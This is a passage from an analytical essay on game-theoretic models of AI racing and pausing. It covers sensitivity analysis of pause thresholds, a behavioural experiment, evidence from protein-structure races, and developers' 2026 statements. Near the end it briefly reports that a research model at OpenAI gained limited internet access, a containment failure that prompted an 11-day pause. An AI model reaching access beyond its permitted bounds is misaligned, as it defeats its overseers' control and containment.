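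The survey questions also don't quite match the model's parameter. The 15% is the chance that a winner who raced causes a catastrophe, and the model assumes that a winner who paused never would. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe is likely however carefully people build would give a high figure in a survey but see little benefit in pausing.

The units of a parameter matter as much as the source of its value. The noise σ should be compared with the 0.15 of capability that racing adds. C measures how bad a disaster would be relative to the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but C rises only if that fear grows faster than the perceived prize. If a government with C = 2 doubles its estimate of the prize but doesn't change its estimate of the disaster, C falls to 1. Two equal states that could keep a joint pause at C =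 2 can't keep it at C = 1.

### What someone would have to believe

It often helps to ask which beliefs about the danger and the damage from a disaster would put a state on one side of the threshold or the other, instead of guessing those values and reporting the result.

Take two equal states with W = 1, and let a state that races alone win 82% of the time, as in the main case. Solving for the danger instead of C gives:

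| C | A joint pause can hold from a danger of | It must hold above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 47% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 99 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Suppose someone thinks a disaster would be 99 times as bad as victory would be good. If they also believe that such states could not sustain a joint pause, they must put the probability that racing leads to disaster below 0.4%. People can debate that figure without debating game theory.

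The condition given by Abraham and colleagues can also be used to find which values would allow a joint pause, which is more useful here because they supply no values of their own. In their one-round game, a joint pause can hold when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A − B is the advantage of coming first over coming second. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, so x is 0.3, and read c as the added probability of disaster times the loss it would bring. If acceleration adds 2 percentage points of risk, the loss must be more than ten times the advantage of coming first for a joint pause to hold.

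### The pause thresholds under other values

Roussel and colleagues' formulas are simple enough to recompute by hand. For two equal states, they give these thresholds for C:

| Change from the main case | A joint pause can hold from | It must hold above |
|---|---|---|
| None (15% risk, σ = 0.1, W = 1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| σ = 0.05 | 2.17 | 53 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 5% risk | 2.93 | 5.16 |
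| 5% risk, with the original speed gain | 6.77 | 32 |

Doubling σ makes luck more important, so a state that races alone wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. The advantage of racing is therefore smaller, and both thresholds fall.

Cutting the risk from 15% to 5% moves the two thresholds in opposite directions because the model, as a simplification, sets the speed a state gains by racing equal to the risk it takes. Cutting the risk to a third therefore also cuts the speed gain to a third. Lower risk makes disaster a weaker deterrent, which raises the first threshold. With a smaller speed gain, a state loses less by holding back against a racing rival, which lowers the second.

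The last row lowers the risk but keeps the speed gain at 0.15, which breaks the link between the two. Both thresholds then more than double. Reading the fifth row as evidence that safer technology makes a pause easier to guarantee therefore relies on the shortcut.

Some conclusions hold despite all of this. In every row, a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria over some range of C. For equal states this can be proved, because 1 + C at the second threshold is always s·e^B times 1 + C at the first, where B is again the speed gain divided by σ. The range exists when that factor is above 1. At 15% risk, this is true for any σ below about 0.92, a value that implies far more luck than Roussel and colleagues consider.

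The position of the first threshold is also fairly stable. As σ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the first threshold rises only from 0.76 to 2.17, while the second rises from 2.16 to 53. A claim that a joint pause can hold at some moderate C is therefore much more robust than a claim about the values of C at which it must hold.

### Why the average misleads

Using the middle of an uncertain parameter's range can mislead when a threshold is nearby. In the careful-or-hasty example, the thresholds are 0.375 and 0.6. If the danger d is equally likely to take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, its average is 0.5, where mutual care and mutual haste are both equilibria. An analyst who looked only at that value would report that the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other, even though the equilibria change below 0.375 and above 0.6.

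Over the range, haste is certain in 29% of cases and care is certain in 33%. Expectations matter only in the remaining 38%. At the average value, the joint risk is 0 or 0.5, depending on the equilibrium. Averaged over the range, the joint risk is 0.08 if developers are careful whenever mutual care is an equilibrium, and 0.27 if they are hasty whenever mutual haste is an equilibrium.

This assumes that the developers know d and only the analyst does not. If the developers are equally uncertain about d, the analyst can use the average to predict what they do, because their payoffs are linear in d and each acts as if d were exactly 0.5. If they settle on haste, they will be hasty even when d is 0.8, and the joint risk will average 0.5 instead of 0.27. An analyst therefore has to decide whose uncertainty a range describes before averaging over it.

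### Believed values and true values

The same parameter can therefore require two values, because developers' choices depend on what they believe it to be, while disasters depend on its true value. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks and rewards alike, and list this assumption among their model's limitations.

Differing perceptions can be dangerous even when nobody is biased. Suppose d is really 0.5 and two developers expect each other to be careful. Each estimates d independently, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1, and acts on that estimate alone. Each has an 11% chance of estimating d at below 0.375, where haste looks better whatever the rival does. The chance that at least one is hasty is 20%, and the joint risk is 8%, compared with zero if both had known d.

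Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study this problem without the rivalry. In their model, several agents all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can launch an initiative whose true value nobody knows. Each launches it if its own estimate is positive, so the highest estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead. If the true value is −1 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent launches it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

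A joint pause has the same weakness, since one state can break it. Even if the average government estimates that C is well above the threshold, the government with the lowest estimate may put it below.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask what the initiative would be worth if the agent's own estimate were the highest. In one of their examples, where the true value is as uncertain as the errors in the estimates, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents and above 1 when there are four. Their calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Developers who read the same papers and run the same tests will tend to make the same errors, so extra developers add less to the risk that someone acts on an overestimate, but comparing estimates will also correct fewer mistakes.

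### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan's paper on prizes and shared hazard is a good test of the procedure because it has far more parameters than the models above, and he states where each comes from. In his model, three laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. When the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

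The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for regulation, which offers them "for the sake of example" after warning that its writers are highly uncertain. The same passage gives the number of companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan instead assigns that 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues, and uses it to fit how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

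The racing speed is an assumption too. Gan has laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research when they race, then fits the contest to produce that choice. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A laboratory that discounts the future at 0.25% a month and counts only a third of the hazard it creates would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.0075. In the model, only the prize for arriving early can make it refuse, so Gan sets the sensitivity of the contest to make the prize exactly offset the laboratory's net gain from delay. At that sensitivity, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by 2.5.

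As Gan points out, this fit determines only the product of the contest's sensitivity and the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain, not the sensitivity itself. He assumes a share of one half. If the share were three-quarters, the same racing speed would imply that a year's lead multiplies the odds by 1.8. If it were one quarter, the lead would multiply them by 6.

**What explains the race.** Gan's headline is that removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Two forces make laboratories race, the contest for the prize and the fact that each counts only its own third of the hazard. He solves the model with both, with either one, and with neither:

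| Forces at work | Share of computing power in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, or 91% of the total drop, while removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard needs three times the safety benefit before it will give up a given private gain, including the gain from the prize.

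Gan's headline figure is for one order of removal and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also reports the figure for the other order and the average of the two, 65%. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, averaging 44%.

If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity makes 50% research an equilibrium. The first-order condition can still be satisfied, but at a payoff minimum, so a laboratory would do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it can. This limit is well within the plausible range, since Gan cites forecasts with median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months.

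There is also no fit when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The surveys of AI researchers he cites have medians of 5% to 10%, although those answers aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. Below the limit, laboratories still race, and they go faster than the assumed speed even without a prize, because a month of delay would save too little to offset discounting.

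In the model, the benefit of delay at a given speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so laboratories may also move fast because they believe the danger is low. Laboratories that put half their computing power into capability research might be pursuing a prize despite a 75% danger, or they might believe the danger is about 12%. Their speed alone can't distinguish the two cases. The cases call for different remedies, since better evidence about the danger would slow the second kind of laboratory but might do little to slow the first.

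If the danger is near 75%, and if laboratories know this, care about surviving to enjoy what they have built, and still race at the assumed speed, then the calibration implies that impatience and uncounted hazard are far too weak to explain the racing.

The 69-month figure depends on further assumptions. Under the common rule, capability research gets 0.06% of computing power, roughly an 800th of its share under racing. Gan assumes that progress depends on the square root of research computing over that whole range. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it about 2,900 times by the end. The rule does not account for what customers lose by waiting. If the rule may delay the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

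### Varying the parameters together

Gan checks his results by changing one parameter at a time. In these checks, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap. It closes 69% at the lower danger and 83% with five laboratories, but he doesn't report a case with both.

The effect of changing two parameters together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the pause model with equal states, doubling σ lowers the second threshold by 6.70, and cutting the risk to 5% lowers it by 3.70. Subtracting both reductions from the original 8.86 would give −1.54, but making both changes at once gives a threshold of 1.70.

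In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues explain how little of the parameter space a modeller explores by changing one parameter at a time. With three parameters, the possible combinations of values form a cube, with the modeller's preferred values at the centre. Changing one parameter at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten parameters the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

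The pause model shows what can hide in the corners. Let C be 2 and the two states equal, and try two values for each of the other parameters:

| Risk when racing | σ | Outcome at W = 1 | Outcome at W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.1 | Either | Either |
| 15% | 0.2 | Either | Pause |
| 5% | 0.1 | Race | Either |
| 5% | 0.2 | Pause | Pause |

Three of the eight combinations guarantee a pause, but changing only one parameter from the main case at the top left misses all three. The direction of the risk's effect also depends on σ. At W = 1, cutting the risk to 5% makes racing certain when σ is 0.1 and pausing certain when σ is 0.2.

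Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how much a result could vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible. Modellers often conflate the two. Counting outcomes in the table is uncertainty analysis. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) describes several sensitivity analysis methods, two of which suit race models.

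Monte Carlo filtering is the natural choice when the result is an outcome rather than a quantity. The modeller draws random values for all parameters at once, sorts the runs by outcome, and compares the inputs in each group. In the small table, every guaranteed pause has σ = 0.2, so σ is the parameter to investigate first.

Sobol' indices divide the variance of the result among the inputs. If each combination is scored 1 when a pause is certain and 0 when it is not, σ alone accounts for 60% of the variance, and the risk and W account for 7% each. The rest, just over a quarter, comes from interactions between inputs, which changing one input at a time cannot detect.

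These percentages depend on both the model and the values in the table. If σ had ranged only from 0.10 to 0.11, it would have looked unimportant. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may trim the ranges of their inputs to keep the results presentable, so a reader should check the ranges before reading the percentages.

Models with many parameters need random or evenly spread samples of parameter values, because three values for each of ten parameters make 59,049 combinations. The models in this literature run in a fraction of a second, so computing time does not justify changing only one parameter at a time, and habit is a likelier reason for doing so. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, which are models of when to make or postpone an investment, and found that most relied on one-at-a-time changes.

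### Trying other functional forms

All of these methods take the model's equations as given. Ecologists have studied what happens when the equations themselves are uncertain. *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* (2022) examines the curve that relates how much a predator eats to how much prey there is. Several formulas can describe the same feeding data, and the model's behaviour can depend on which one the modeller picks.

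The success function plays a similar part in a race model. Suppose luck follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, with the spread chosen so that a state racing alone against an equal still wins 82% of the time. At a capability gap of 0.2, the cost at which a laggard would join a pausing leader rises only from 3.56 to 3.68, but the cost at which it would pause even against a racing leader rises from 16 to 31. The second threshold changes more because a laggard that pauses against a racing leader is so far behind that its chance of winning depends on the extreme tail, where the two distributions differ most.

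Trying two formulas is better than trying one, but there are always more. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator-prey model with the Allee effect* (2021) instead tests a prediction against every function that meets a few stated assumptions. The same approach works for one of the pause thresholds. For two equal states, the cost at which a joint pause can hold depends on the success function only through P⁺, the chance that a state wins if it alone races:

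1 + C ≥ W(1 − 1/(2P⁺)) / (1 − s).

Since P⁺ cannot exceed 1, the right-hand side is at most W/(2(1 − s)). With W = 1 and a 15% risk, a joint pause is therefore an equilibrium at any C of 2.33 or more, under every success function that gives equal states equal chances. However, the threshold above which a pause must hold grows without limit as the careful state's chance of winning approaches zero.

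A middle course between using a single formula and allowing every possible one is to allow limited departures from the one assumed. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, start from the distribution a researcher assumed, allow departures from it up to a chosen size, and compute the smallest and largest answers the model can then give. A rough version for the pause model needs only a range for P⁺. If racing alone against an equal wins between 70% and 90% of the time, the value of C from which a joint pause can hold lies between 0.90 and 1.96, and the value above which it must hold lies between 2.8 and 22.

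## Checking the models against observed behaviour

Varying a model's assumptions shows which conclusions depend on them, but not whether people behave as the model predicts. So far there is little evidence on whether they do. Economists have run many experiments on contests, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Their own experiment of July 2026 is a rare direct test of a race in which rushing is both faster and more dangerous. Players who rush endanger only themselves, so the experiment tests the temptation to rush but not the effect of a shared disaster.

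### An experiment with 340 players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in the race described earlier, where an unsafe move takes a company half a step further than a safe one but may make the winner lose everything it has earned. After every round, the players saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. A safe move paid 1 unit against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe move paid 2.4 and 2 respectively. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and the maximum probability of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

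The table sets the model's equilibria beside the share of unsafe moves from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium, two fixed strategies | Equilibrium with copying strategies added | Observed unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | Both unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both safe | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that the 90% group would play safe more often than the 60% group, but it did not. The game with two fixed strategies allows either outcome at both levels, so it is consistent with this result. The larger game predicts a switch from constant unsafe play to constant safe play, but no such switch occurred. The 60% group was close to the model's switching point, so a small error in the model could have put both groups on the same side of it, but then nearly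 everyone in both groups should have played safe.

The 10% group did play unsafe more often. At a 10% risk, two players who always play unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play safe (61.2 units each against 59). This advantage disappears at a risk of about 13%. But Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and ran the three groups at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and the influence paired players have on each other.

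**Behind, level or ahead.** The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from an analysis that was not planned in advance. A graph shows that players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. The regression gives a narrower result. After a round in which both players were safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 26%. For a player who is unsafe half the time when level, that means being unsafe 57% of the time when a step behind and 43% when a step ahead. This estimate is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's opening move. After a round in which both players were unsafe, the regression gives the opposite result, with the same player unsafe 45% of the time when a step behind and 55% when a step ahead.

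A player's position is also hard to separate from the history of play in this design. Nobody had a head start, so the only way to get ahead was to make more unsafe moves than the rival. A player two steps behind faced a rival who had made four more unsafe moves, and may have been retaliating rather than trying to catch up. Giving one player a random head start would separate the two motives.

**The rival's last move** was the strongest influence in the main regressions. A player's odds of making an unsafe move more than doubled if the rival had just made one. The odds nearly doubled in the same situation for players whose own last move was safe. A second regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, puts that last increase at about a third, and its estimate narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences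 between pairs.

**Risk preferences.** Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict unsafe play.

Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who choose among the two fixed and two copying strategies by imitation, as in Han and colleagues' model. They did not estimate which strategy each participant used. The simulation matches the observed frequencies best when imitation is very noisy. At the best fit, a simulated player who sees another strategy earning 50 units more adopts it only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. With that much noise, predicted behaviour changes gradually where the equilibrium analysis has sharp thresholds.

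A laboratory game can show whether people respond to incentives in the direction a model predicts. It can also expose a prediction that fails in the model's own setting, as the predicted switch between 60% and 90% did. It can't supply values for real developers' rivalry or their losses from a disaster. The players stood to lose a few pounds and had two minutes for each move, whereas a company or government has far more at stake and deliberates for far longer. The experiment also had no group playing without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made anyone less careful.

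### Rushed protein structures

Better evidence on that point comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shape of a protein. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) combined three of these scores into a quality index in *Race to the Bottom*. More promising proteins should draw more rivals, so they also predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.

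Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations. Those at the 90th percentile were more likely to be the subject of a race (about 10% against 6%). Scientists finished their work on these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Controlling for structure size shrinks the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many proteins as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Quality also falls as promise rises in these groups, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes, 0.4 standard deviations, is their preferred estimate of the effect of competition.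 They assume that any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of team equally.

They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine that a rival team was very probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that there was probably no rival. Yet their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. If these answers are accurate, most of the extra speed did not come from skipping checks, which would count against models in which every gain in speed reduces safety by an equal amount. But scientists may admit to haste more readily than to carelessness, and only about one in ten of those invited replied.

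Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that scientists who lose a race for priority receive 21% fewer citations. If only citations mattered, that would be a rivalry of about 0.2, which is apparently enough to make people rush.

Scientists in the study did not risk a shared disaster by rushing. Another team can fix a poor structure, after 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The study therefore supports the assumption that competition lowers care, but it does not show how much danger would make competitors stop.

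### The events of 2026 as evidence

For AI laboratories, the closest we can come to testing the models is to compare them with what the laboratories' leaders say and do. At best, a single choice shows which side of a threshold a developer is on. If two equal developers are both racing in the main case of Roussel and colleagues' pause model, we can infer only that C, the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of a safe win, is at most 8.86. When luck matters less in the race (σ = 0.05), that upper limit rises to about 53.

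At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Hassabis's answer bears on the lower threshold, where restraint becomes the best response to a restrained rival. Amodei's answer is less informative, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Even if Hassabis would act as he said, his answer gives only one inequality with several unknowns. In the careful-or-hasty example with q = 0.8, a developer with e = 1 and d = 0.4 would give the same answer as one with e = 0.5 and d = 0.2.

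In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these laboratories could in theory have slowed down at any time, but the laboratories' proposals depend on the others joining in and partly on regulation.

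Developers' calls for collective action suggest that they are below the upper threshold, above which a developer holds back whatever its rivals do. The calls don't show that developers are above the lower threshold, because a developer could want collective action either in a coordination game, to be assured that its rivals will hold back, or in a prisoner's dilemma, to have its rivals bound. A leading developer might also welcome rules that preserve its lead. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that intervention could mainly protect established firms.

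The White House accord of September sets no limit on speed, so a firm could sign it whether it is above or below either threshold. The signatures are therefore almost no evidence of willingness to pause. If the accord's safety controls work, they could even make a pause harder to sustain, because in the pause model both thresholds rise when risk falls and the gain in speed stays the same.

**OpenAI's pause.** OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This is the only one of the four events in which a developer stopped, so it seems to bear on the upper threshold. But the stop lasted only 11 days. If a year's lead multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5, as in Gan's calibration, losing 11 days lowers a 50% chance of winning to about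 49.3%. OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix a containment failure, whatever it thought of a shared catastrophe. Its willingness to stop for 11 days to repair a fault may therefore not extend to stopping for a year.

A longer pause with a stated condition would reveal more. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan in which one laboratory stops training, then resumes if the others don't follow. Their responses would show whether one developer's restraint changes what the rest do. Irving warns, however, that a promise to pause only if others do requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. An outside analyst would face the same ambiguity, since a rival that kept training might want to win regardless of the consequences or might doubt that the pause was real.

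### The objection that there is no finish line

All of this assumes that there is a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that competition between the United States and China has no finish line and offers little lasting reward for being ahead. Knowledge about AI leaks quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Customers switch easily between models, so an early lead does not lock them in. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, or by threatening it into submission.

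If they are right, winner-take-all models set W too high. For two equal states in the pause model, a joint pause must hold if C is above 8.86 when W is 1, but C only has to be above 0.97 when W is 0.2.

A race can be modelled without a finish line or a lasting prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms earn profits indefinitely, and each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Suppose that a firm's own development raises its profits by 30% a year, that its rival's development lowers them by 20% a year, and that the hazard grows as the technology advances. If the firms decided together, they would stop when the hazard reached 10% a year, because advancing side by side raises each firm's profits by only 10% a year. Acting separately, they stop only when the hazard reaches 30% a year. This holds in every equilibrium of the model, even though each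 firm sees at once when the other stops.

Leaks would weaken the incentive to race but not remove it. As a rough extension of the example, suppose that half of each advance also reaches the rival. A firm's gain from pushing on and the hazard at which it stops then both fall from 30% to 20%. Arbel and Tokson's evidence on leaks is therefore a reason to change the payoffs in a way that favours restraint. The lack of a finish line also favours restraint, because a developer that breaks an agreement has to face the response. Fudenberg and Koh show in their second paper that the threat of racing later can persuade firms to hold back now.

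Modellers can also point out that developers' choices depend on how large they believe the prize is. Arbel and Tokson quote the US government's AI Action Plan, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance", and suggest that such talk may create the race it describes. A government that believes this rhetoric will act as if W were high, even if it is actually low. Persuading governments that a lead is temporary would then make a pause easier to reach.

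The hardest case for the objection is AI that improves itself, since a small lead might then grow too quickly for anyone to close. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a durable lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Models with continuing profits fit better than models with a single winner if returns do diminish, but the reverse may be true if they don't.
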